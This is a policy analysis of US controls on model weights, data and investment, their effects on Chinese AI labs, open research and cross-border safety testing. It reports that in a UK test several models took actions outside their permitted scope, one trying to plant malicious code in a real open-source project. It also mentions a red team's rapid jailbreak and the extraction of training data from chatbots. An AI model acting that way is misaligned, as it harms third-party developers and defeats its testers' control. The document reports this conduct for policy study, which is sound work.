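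Ding's conviction could not penalize the companies around him. On October 19 the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2023: Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus, two of its funds, and a partnership that one of the funds owns. Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. This is a mild penalty for Zhisuan, which had probably never expected much American money. It may matter more to MiraclePlus, which depends on attracting founders and co-investors, and it might lead other Chinese investors to ask where an applicant's technology came from.

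### Personal data

The Justice Department's grace period for companies under the Data Security Program ended on July 8, 2025. Everdell and Lowenthal (2025), in *Evading DOJ Crosshairs As Data Security Open Season Starts*, expected the department to start looking for test cases after that date. They thought it would probably scrutinize even an inadvertent leak by a chatbot, for example if someone asked a model trained on location data where military personnel regularly gather outside cities.

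The program is less than two years old, so the number of public cases is not yet a useful measure of it. Cadence's conduct began ten years before its plea, and the Megaspeed inquiry has lasted more than two years without public charges. There would probably be few public cases this early whether companies were obeying the new rule or ignoring it.

The rule gives the department some help in detecting violations. An American who rejects an offer to take part in prohibited data brokerage has to report it within 14 business days, so a Chinese buyer who approaches several companies risks being reported by any that refuses. The rule also requires audits and records for restricted deals. But these measures may miss a willing buyer and seller, who can transfer a file of 12,000 patients' records in seconds and invoice it as "consulting services".

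Enforcement is easier when a chatbot reveals its training data. An investigator can open an account, try to extract the data with published techniques, and keep the transcript as evidence. Anyone can reproduce the violation until the developer fixes the model. This may be the only violation in any of the three regimes that officials could detect without help from a participant.

The rule has probably had its largest effect on contracts. Everdell and Lowenthal warn that a clause forbidding a Chinese investor to see sensitive data does not exempt a deal unless the investment is purely passive. Such advice presumably leads some clients to abandon deals, but nobody outside the companies sees those decisions, so this effect cannot be counted.

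### Investments

Treasury received roughly 100 notices of lawful deals in 21 months. The best-known inquiry concerned the American venture firm Benchmark's stake in Manus, but China's government is the only one known to have broken up a deal involving that company.

The program's budget is very small. Congress authorized up to $150 million to carry out the COINS Act, but Egan, Leiter and colleagues report in *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* that Treasury requested under $10 million for the program, with authority to hire seven more civilians. The authorization only sets a ceiling, and Treasury cannot spend the money until Congress separately appropriates it.

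Seven people could comfortably read five notices a month, but they could not look for unreported deals. That would mean searching Chinese company registers, fund documents and press releases in two languages, then working out how many operations a start-up used to train its model. Treasury's proposed ban on investment in any Chinese AI developer would simplify the last step. But investors do not file notices for prohibited deals, so the ban would also end Treasury's only routine source of information about AI deals.

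Treasury could reduce the burden on everyone by naming covered companies. Egan and colleagues note that the act suggests, but does not require, a public list. The list would not be exhaustive, so an investor who found no match would still have to investigate. Even so, the rules would be much easier to enforce for listed companies than for those covered only by a definition.

### Naming the recipient

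Export controls already restrict sales to particular companies through the Entity List, and BIS presumes that it will refuse licenses for many of them. Now that weights have no entry of their own on the Commerce Control List, the Entity List is the most important American control on who may buy them.

The seven companies that BIS added to the Entity List in late November are in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the reason, a "significant risk" that they are or will become involved in diverting advanced chips, and notes that BIS did not say a diversion had occurred. This standard of proof is much lower than a court's. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist*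 (2026). Anthropic attributed the most distillation to Alibaba, but BIS listed the subsidiary over chips.

Zhou had found no listing over distillation by mid-October, and a November 20 report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on competition with China still included the recommendation "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction." Diplomacy may be part of the reason. In July, after senior US officials raised the possibility of sanctions and trade restrictions over distillation, China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of "AI hegemonism" and threatened countermeasures (AsiaOne, *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes*, 2026).

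Zhipu is the best test case for how listing affects an AI developer. BIS listed it in January 2025 for helping to modernize China's military. According to the House report, an American developer found in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits on its own about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. The National Institute of Standards and Technology called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

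Twenty months on the US Entity List did not keep Zhipu from becoming one of the leading developers of open models, in the field that most worried the US government. It might have done better without the listing, and there is no comparable unlisted company to check this against. But the listing did not cover the main things Zhipu needed. The company could rent chips abroad without an export taking place, hire people, read published research and prompt American models under other names. It has also partly opened a data center that runs on Chinese chips.

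#### Affiliates

A listed company can buy through a subsidiary that is not on the list. BIS tried to close this gap on September 30, 2025, with the Affiliates Rule, which extends the owners' restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed companies. The rule adds the owners' stakes together, so it would cover a firm owned 30 percent by one listed company and 25 percent by another.

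The rule was in force for about six weeks, which is too short to measure any effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it on November 10, 2025, as part of a trade truce in which China suspended new controls on rare-earth exports. BIS later extended the suspension to January 10, 2027. It gave no reason for the extension but said it would consider the public comments on the rule in later rulemaking. Exporters cannot tell whether the rule will apply in February 2027.

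The suspension matters more for weights than for chips. Suppose a US developer sells the weights of a closed model to a Singaporean company that Zhipu wholly owns and that is not itself on the list. Selling advanced chips to that company would require a license because its parent has its headquarters in China, but no such rule covers weights. With the Affiliates Rule suspended, the developer needs a license only if it knows that the weights will go on to Zhipu or to a prohibited use. Zhipu's ownership is a warning sign that obliges the developer to ask, and the subsidiary can answer that it wants the model for its own customers.

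Without the rule, BIS has to find and name each company. It listed three Megaspeed companies in three countries, along with four others, and gave "7Road International" as an alias of two of them. Registering a new company takes a few days, but BIS took two years to list these.

### Delays at Zhipu and Moonshot

The strongest evidence of denied capability so far is a November 26 Reuters report, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Two unnamed people said Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so. One of them blamed the delay partly on American developers' safeguards against distillation, and said the new US rule on rented chips could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

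Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. That would put its next model, Kimi K4, at around mid-2027, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the safeguards had also slowed its work.

The chip rule can hardly explain why a model due in November was late, because it took effect only on November 19 and gives existing operators until February 17 to comply. Any effects so far are therefore due to the safeguards or to ordinary trouble with a very large model. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind Zhipu's stopgap release, GLM-5.4. The effects attributed to the chip rule are all forecasts. "Entirely" is also a strong condition, since BIS will decide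 license applications case by case and does not restrict smaller rentals.

Later delays will be harder to sort out. In principle one could use the fact that the laboratories depend on foreign computing to different degrees. Let c be the share of its computing that a laboratory rents abroad, s the delay that safeguards cause, and r the delay that the chip rule would cause a laboratory that rented everything. Then the total delay is

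D = s + r·c.

As an invented example, suppose Moonshot rents 90 percent of its compute abroad and is delayed by six months, while Zhipu rents 40 percent and is delayed by three. The difference of 0.5 in c, the share rented abroad, accounts for the three-month difference in delay, so r is six months and s is about 0.6 months, or 18 days. This method assumes that safeguards delay both laboratories equally, which they probably do not.

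Moonshot is already adapting to both. It has begun distilling Google's and Meta's models, which became attractive substitutes with their latest releases. It is also trying to rent more computing in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Zhipu says a new design lets GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models with two to three trillion. If that is right, a shortage of computing has pushed Zhipu toward more efficient methods, which make the shortage matter less.

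The sources are anonymous, and people at a laboratory that is behind schedule may prefer blaming foreign restrictions to admitting their own mistakes. But the account fits Anthropic's description in September of Zhipu abandoning one Claude model because its safeguards had degraded the answers. It also suggests that private companies' account bans and filters have so far delayed Chinese developers more visibly than any rule on weights or data.

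A White House official said in July that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips to build Kimi K3, but Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House*). If the official was right, the chip controls did not keep Moonshot from getting the hardware for a leading model, and the government found out only after the model was finished. If Nvidia's chief executive was right, Moonshot may have rented the hardware it needed. Either account would be a reason to expect less from the older chip controls and possibly more from the new rule, which covers rentals.

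Companies outside China have also started reacting to that rule. The Business Times reports that data centers in Asia are sounding out American clients to replace Chinese demand, and that Malaysia plans to alert its data centers to the blacklisted firms. A data center that finds an American tenant no longer has that capacity to rent to Moonshot, so this might have a more lasting effect than any prosecution.

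### What an inspector could see

BIS had a budget of about $191 million in fiscal 2025, not much more than the value of the chips in the Hao Global case. That year it had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. Congress has since given it more money. Export control officers visit buyers abroad to check that controlled goods are at the location listed on the license. They need the host government's cooperation to do this, which BIS agents had at Megaspeed.

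An inspector who visits a data center with 95 servers can count them and compare serial numbers with the exporter's records. If ten are missing, the operator has to explain where they went. Copying model weights, however, leaves the original file in place. The inspector can compute a hash, a short number derived from every bit of the file, to confirm that the licensed copy is on the licensed machine, but the hash can't show whether another copy exists elsewhere.

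The network is a better place to look. A cluster that sends its users 100,000 tokens a second produces about 400 kilobytes of text per second. At that rate, the two-terabyte file from the earlier example equals 58 days of normal output. Copying it over the network in a single night should therefore stand out in the traffic logs, provided that someone other than the person who copied it keeps and checks them. An insider with physical access can copy the file without using the network.

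Investigators usually cannot identify a stolen model by its hash, because changing a single weight changes the hash, and a thief would normally fine-tune the model or store it at lower precision. If investigators can get the suspect's file, they can still compare the two sets of weights, because light fine-tuning leaves most of the numbers close to the originals. If they can only send prompts, they depend on the developer having planted a secret phrase that triggers a particular reply only in its own model.

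| What the inspector wants to know | Eight-chip server | Weights file | Unpublished training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it at the licensed site? | Serial number | Hash of the file | Not applicable |
| Is there another one elsewhere? | Sales records | Cannot be ruled out | Cannot be ruled out |
| Did it leave? | An empty rack | Traffic logs, if it left over the network | Nothing, unless someone copied documents |
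| Is someone else using it? | Power use, customer records | Comparison of weights, or a planted phrase | Perhaps a resemblance in published results |

The developer holds nearly everything in the middle column. Google found Ding's uploads, and American developers found most of the evidence of distillation. But none of the three regimes requires a developer to keep traffic logs for its weights, plant a phrase in a model or tell the government that someone has taken a copy.

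## Effects on open research and on safety cooperation

Officials have caught few violators under the three US regimes, but the rules have changed what law-abiding people do. Universities, data repositories and conference organizers have had to decide how cautious to be about rules whose limits even lawyers find unclear. Some of the reported effects are documented by institutions' announcements or by counts of papers or people, while others are forecasts, often by groups that had asked for a looser rule.

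### Data repositories and universities

The largest documented change came from NIH, a research funder. On April 4, 2025, the agency closed its controlled-access repositories to institutions in the six countries that the Justice Department's bulk-data rule targets, according to its *Implementation Update* (2025). An NIH spokesperson quoted in Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases* said the agency was also ending projects already under way. The ban covered 21 databases, according to *Researchers from China and five other ‘countries of concern’ barred* (2025), a news report that the University of Marburg reposted.

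The Justice Department's rule does not cover unpaid sharing, but NIH can set stricter terms for its own repositories and has done so.

One of the closed databases, SEER, holds US cancer statistics. Researchers in mainland China published 1,566 papers using it between 1999 and August 2020, including 459 in 2019. These counts give an idea of how much work the ban could stop, but they don't measure its actual effect, since some of these scientists will have found other data. In *US Access Ban to Biomedical Data to Hinder Innovative Int'l Cooperation Projects*, from the Chinese news service Yicai Global, experts expected the ban to damage important joint projects, but they were speaking three days after it began.

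In July 2025, PhysioNet, a repository of medical research data run from MIT, changed its policy to block certain data sets for anyone with an internet address or affiliation in the six countries, and for covered persons elsewhere (*Access Restrictions Under DOJ Data Security Program*, 2025). PhysioNet hosts the hospital notes that Lehman, Jain and colleagues used to test whether a language model leaks patient data. If those notes are among the blocked sets, a privacy researcher in Beijing can no longer repeat that experiment.

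PhysioNet gave legal obligations as its reason. The bulk-data rule may not have created any, because the data is free and the rule does not cover gifts. But users of such repositories usually sign a data use agreement, and the universities' association COGR had asked the department whether signing one counts as "licensing of access", which the rule bans. A careful repository could well choose not to take the legal risk.

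Universities have reacted very differently. UC Merced's *DOJ Bulk Data Rule*, a guide for the university's staff, requires approval before any collaboration or transfer involving a country of concern, even if the data falls below the legal thresholds. The guide also lists research collaborations among the restricted transactions, although the rule restricts only vendor, employment and investment agreements. Harvard Dataverse's *DOJ Data Security Program*, a notice from another large repository, only explains the rule and links to the official guidance.

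Compliance officers have reason to interpret an unclear rule strictly. If an officer sees a 1 percent chance that a transfer breaks the rule, a civil penalty of $370,000 amounts to an expected cost of $3,700, and the officer gets no credit for the paper that the transfer would have made possible. Rules with heavy penalties and unclear limits will therefore usually stop some lawful work, and governments should take this into account when writing them.

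The main forecast of harm is COGR's *Comments Submitted in Response to Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024), written on behalf of more than 220 research institutions. COGR expected the rule to "significantly impede" public health research because its exemptions cover federally funded projects and certain clinical trials but not privately funded work. It gave the example of an emerging disease, when scientists need to exchange genomic data with the country where the outbreak began. The department's lenient view of co-authorship in the final rule addressed part of this concern. The forecast is plausible for projects that involve payment, but nobody can test it until such an outbreak occurs.

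### The NeurIPS sanctions clause

A US foundation runs NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences. On March 23, 2026, the organizers published a handbook that barred submissions from institutions under US sanctions and linked to a government search tool. The tool covers much more than the list a conference must follow. For example, it includes Chinese companies such as Megvii and CloudWalk because Americans may not buy their shares, but that restriction doesn't cover reviewing their papers.

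The organizers apologized four days later, blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers and changed the link, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. By then the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), which funds and assesses many Chinese scientists, had stopped paying for travel to the conference. CAST's *Statement* (2026) announced this and said that it would no longer count papers accepted there as representative achievements in applications for its funding. CAST kept both measures after the apology.

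The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) quotes a Chinese scientist who had helped run earlier conferences as saying that many colleagues would not submit papers, for fear that it might look "politically incorrect" at home. Losing those papers would matter to the conference, because Tsinghua University had the most authors among its accepted papers in 2025, ahead of Google. Funding has been withdrawn, but the loss of papers was still a forecast at the time. Comparing the Chinese share of accepted papers in 2025 and 2026 would test it.

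US law had not required the wider ban. In 2004 the Treasury office that runs sanctions reversed the same kind of mistake of its own, a ruling that would have made journals ask permission before editing papers from embargoed countries. Both errors were short-lived, but researchers who had to plan around the NeurIPS clause for four days now know that it could happen again.

### Fewer joint papers and fewer arrivals

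For many years, American and Chinese researchers wrote more AI papers together than any other pair of countries. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, counted 9,660 joint papers in 2021, five times as many as in 2010. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.4 million AI publications from 2000 to 2025 and found that collaboration peaked between 2017 and 2021, then split into two clusters, one centered on China and one on the United States. Zhang told The Wire China that the US-China partnership peaked in 2019. Zhang's findings are compatible with HAI's count, since the number of joint papers can keep growing while their share of a fast-growing field falls.

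The decline has been measured, but its timing makes it hard to attribute to the rules on weights, data or investment. It began before the chip controls of October 2022 and long before the data and investment rules of 2025, and BIS never enforced its entry on model weights. American scientists who spoke to The Wire China mentioned visa restrictions and the China Initiative, a Justice Department program against economic espionage that began in 2018 and mostly ended up investigating scholars of Chinese heritage. The pandemic must also have contributed.

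According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year alone. Together, these figures imply that arrivals had fallen by 45 percent over the several years before the latest drop.

No export rule changed abruptly enough to explain the last drop. Deemed-export rules have covered foreign staff for decades and rarely require a license for AI work. Immigration policy and better jobs elsewhere seem much more likely causes, though the index does not measure causes. A computer science professor at a leading American public university told The Wire China that it had become very hard to find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. He also said he was very careful about contact with Chinese colleagues, although his research is public, because "everyone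 tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side".

### While the June order stood

The June 2026 order had the most direct effect on outside researchers, because they lost access to the two Anthropic models overnight and regained Fable 5 only on July 1. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the order also covered cybersecurity defenders in partner countries. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the cyber and technology sectors.

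The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Fable 5 when the order came. On June 9, three days before the order, Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), wrote that the team had built a jailbreak for single questions within a few hours of access. In two more days the team extended it so that it sometimes allowed several harmful steps in a row (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Most AISI staff are foreign persons under the order, so the order, which the government justified by citing a jailbreak, presumably interrupted a team that was finding and reporting jailbreaks.

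The measured loss is about two and a half weeks of access. The number of studies this delayed is unknown, and most could probably resume in July. Analysts were more worried about what would follow. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, suggested that the order might be the "tip of the spear" and that governments would increasingly treat AI development as a security matter. In September, American developers held models back from British testers, which fits that forecast better than the order's quick end does.

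### The case that the costs are small

A defender of the rules can accept nearly all of this evidence and still argue that the rules did little harm. Published work stayed outside the export controls throughout. The NeurIPS ban lasted only four days because the law did not require it. Joint papers were already declining, and other causes better explain the steepest fall in arrivals. On this view, the guidance should be clearer, but the rules can stay as they are.

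Openness also has drawbacks. *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* examines how quickly authors now mass-produce papers from nine large health data sets. The share of these papers whose last author works in China rose from 27 percent in 2022 to 45 percent in 2025, an increase of 8,679 papers a year. Many of those papers may be good, but the growth is a reason not to treat every paper that a data ban prevents as a loss to medicine.

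FDD, which campaigns for tighter restrictions, argues in its *NIH Public Comment* (2026) that scholars linked to the Chinese state have used federally funded projects as a source of basic research and high-quality data for military modernization. What Chinese weapons programs gained from American repositories is about as hard to measure as what science lost when NIH closed them.

The defense seems right about the text of the rules but seems to understate their effects. UC Merced's approval requirement and PhysioNet's blocks exist because of the bulk-data rule, even if the rule did not require them. A ban on selling Americans' genomes may still be worth the burden on research, but that burden is heavier than the exemptions suggest.

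### What safety researchers need to exchange

Cross-border safety work can involve sharing a finding, a set of test questions, permission to use a model or the model itself. US rules treat these quite differently, and the strictest rules do not always apply to the most dangerous item.

| What the partners exchange | What it allows | US rules, December 2026 | Other obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | Learning from each other's failures | Free if published or meant for publication | The company has to agree |
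| Test sets | Comparing models on the same tasks | Free if public; secret ones may need a license if they contain listed know-how | A leaked test loses its value |
| Access to a hosted model | Looking for dangerous abilities and bad behavior | No license, unless Commerce sends a letter like the one in June | The developer can refuse, and the White House can ask it to |
| Weights | Checking whether safeguards survive fine-tuning; studying the model's inner workings | Usually no license, except for blacklisted recipients and prohibited uses | Developers of closed models almost never agree, and nobody can recall a copy |

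An American laboratory could lawfully send a closed model's weights to a Chinese safety institute that is on no blacklist, but might need a license to send it secret test questions about producing a pathogen, even though the institute could do far more with the weights.

Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, alongside the leading American developers. Eight months later, BIS put the company on the Entity List. American researchers can still read Zhipu's papers and send it published work, but they would need a license to send it an unpublished report that counts as technology under the export rules, even one on a safety problem that both sides have promised to work on.

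### Which topics rivals could share

In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) asked which safety topics a government could let its researchers work on with a rival. They chose four areas where cooperation was starting or had prominent supporters, and rated each against four risks:

- the joint work might advance AI abilities in general;
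- it might help the rival catch up;
- it might expose secrets in another field, such as the defenses of a power grid;
- it might give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Verification means checking a claim that someone has already made, such as that a model learned from a particular data set. Finding out what data the model learned from, without such a claim to check, is an evaluation. Infrastructure includes shared software and computing.

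| Area | Advances AI in general | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

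If minimal counts as 0, minimal to moderate as 1 and moderate as 2, the total scores are 0 for protocols, 2 for verification, 5 for evaluations and 6 for infrastructure. Bucknall and colleagues did not add up scores, but they also judged protocols and verification to be the easier two.

One reason for caution about sharing evaluation methods is that a good tester tries to get the most out of a model. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers later built the idea into their products. A laboratory that shares its best testing techniques may therefore also share ways to make a model stronger.

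The ranking reflects the judgment of 22 authors, mostly at Western institutions. It covers only risks, so an area could rank well because it is unimportant. The risk ratings for protocols and verification are low partly because the team assumed that partners would avoid sensitive subjects. One could apply the same assumption to evaluations by testing only for bias or false statements, tests that the paper describes as safe to share. Part of the gap in scores may therefore come from comparing the less sensitive part of one field with the whole of another.

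Joint work on verification has a legal problem that the table does not show. Some of the most useful proposals build the checking mechanism into the AI chip, so that inspectors could confirm how much computing a country had used. Designing such a mechanism together could require detailed knowledge of the chip, and technology for developing advanced chips is on the Commerce Control List. A joint project in one of the two easier areas could therefore fall under some of the strictest US controls, which would not apply to a joint study of chatbot bias.

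Countries have shared safety technology with enemies before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. It could do so because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons. A standard for reporting incidents could be shared on the same basis, but reinforcement learning from human feedback could not, because explaining it properly also explains how to build a better product.

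### How governments test foreign models

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has no legal right to see American models, so it depends on the developers' consent, which until recently they usually gave. In late 2024 it tested OpenAI's o1 before release, together with its American counterpart. Anthropic let it study an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 for *Investigating models for misalignment*. In April 2026 it tested a preview of Mythos, which became the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

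AISI's July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5 and other models shows what such access can reveal. The testers gave the models internet access and switched off the filters against cyber misuse. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that they reviewed 122 runs across seven models and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, a model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that the developer refused the code and that AISI found no resulting harm.

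Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only, so an ordinary customer could not have run this test. If the June order had still been in force, Anthropic would have needed a license to let AISI run it. Giving testers access also carries a risk, since their precautions failed to keep the model away from a third party's software. AISI has since begun building real-time monitoring and tighter network controls.

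Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without giving it to AISI first. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that this had never happened before with a major model and that comparable American organizations did get access. Anthropic gave no public explanation. On September 25, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that AISI would not get to test either company's new models.

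The explanation emerged in October, when the Trump administration withdrew a request that developers not share new models with AISI before release. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026) reported the withdrawal, citing the Telegraph. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then confirmed that pre-release access would continue (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). None of the three regimes had changed in the meantime. Companies have good reason to grant the requests of a government that can send a letter like Lutnick's, so that government may not need a rule.

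Opinions differ on whether the loss of access would matter. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI, its American counterpart. If he is right, American testers could not simply take over AISI's work. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, expects Washington to treat its lead in AI as a security asset and therefore see foreign testing as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex concluded that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Britain could probably require this for models sold there, but it could not compel an American company to hand over a model sold only in the United States.

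The European Union has had even less access. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, and by then the model was no longer Anthropic's latest.

### Talks between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments have had little contact on AI compared with their scientists, and safety research was never a large part of the governments' talks. Presidents Biden and Xi first discussed AI at a summit in 2023, and officials held a meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

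The Trump administration has been less interested in joint oversight. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, while China endorsed multilateral oversight. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* calls this a reversal of both countries' positions from two years earlier. The Chengdu exchange on distillation in July 2026 concerned an American complaint about Chinese companies, not a shared safety problem. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* notes that China has been quicker than the United States to pass AI laws, such as requirements for public chatbots, so the two countries would at least have different experiences to compare.

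Chinese experts take part in shared assessments of the evidence. Contributors from 30 countries, including the United States and China, wrote the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, published in May 2024. But China was not among the founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which ran a joint testing trial in 2024 using British and Singaporean software. AISI's *Inspect* software is public, so a Chinese laboratory could run the same tests on its own models and publish the results without anyone's permission. This would be a modest start that would not require either government to trust the other.

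### Changing the rules to protect safety work

BIS could add a license exception to the EAR for safety testing by approved testers. It would do little at present, because BIS's published opinions do not treat using a hosted model as an export. It would matter for tests that contain listed know-how, and if Commerce sent another letter like the one in June. Lutnick demanded an individual license for every export, so BIS would have to state that the exception also applies to models under such a letter.

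If BIS defined the exception by purpose, a Chinese hacking unit could call itself a testing laboratory. Naming the approved institutes would make this much less likely, but the exception would still let foreign governments with their own intelligence services receive models without safeguards. The testers would also produce working methods of breaking the safeguards, as AISI did with Fable 5 in a few hours, and a spy could steal those methods. A list would probably leave out Chinese institutes and most independent researchers, who have the most trouble getting access now.

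**A safe harbor for safety research.** A safe harbor protects people from penalties if they meet certain conditions. For the Data Security Program, COGR proposed exempting research without federal funding, or at least issuing a general license, which permits a whole class of deals without individual applications. It argued that applying individually is too slow in an outbreak. But a Chinese genomics company could fund a "research project" at an American hospital and receive thousands of genomes as a partner. The department could exclude projects that a covered person pays for, which would prevent the most obvious abuse but also leave out some genuine joint studies.

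A safe harbor in the EAR could extend the definition of published material to dangerous data sets that researchers share only with vetted colleagues. This would remove the incentive to release such data to everyone just to avoid export controls. But if the exemption covered anything labeled "safety", a laboratory could use it to send unpublished training methods to a competitor in Beijing. A safer exemption would list what qualifies, such as failure reports, harmful prompts and tools for detecting deception.

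The pending House bill on distillation may need a safe harbor too. Researchers who study a model's failures often send it very large numbers of unusual requests, sometimes against the company's terms of service, and the bill relies heavily on breaches of those terms. An exemption for academic work would protect these researchers. It would also have protected the Shanghai Jiao Tong University team that trained a version of Qwen on answers from OpenAI's o1, whose work was academic and published.

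**Access without the weights.** BIS could write its old opinions on remote computing into the EAR and state that using a hosted model is not an export. Foreign testers would then have a regulation to rely on, and Commerce would find it harder to send another letter like the one in June. Such a rule could mistakenly protect distillers too, and a limit on the number of requests would not separate them from testers. After the July incident, AISI scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past tests, containing close to four million messages. If half of those were model replies, AISI has collected more than ten times the 150,000 exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February 2026.

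Some tests also need more than the model's answers. Testing whether fine-tuning removes a model's safeguards requires changing the weights, and interpretability researchers need to see the calculations inside the model. For these tests, the tester can send code to the developer's servers and get back only the results. Bucknall and colleagues point to early trials of secure environments that also keep the test questions private, so the developer cannot train its model on them. A Chinese institute could test an American model this way without receiving the weights or revealing its questions. The institute would stay below the November rule's threshold as long as it used fewer than about 758 H100s, but the developer would still have to agree.
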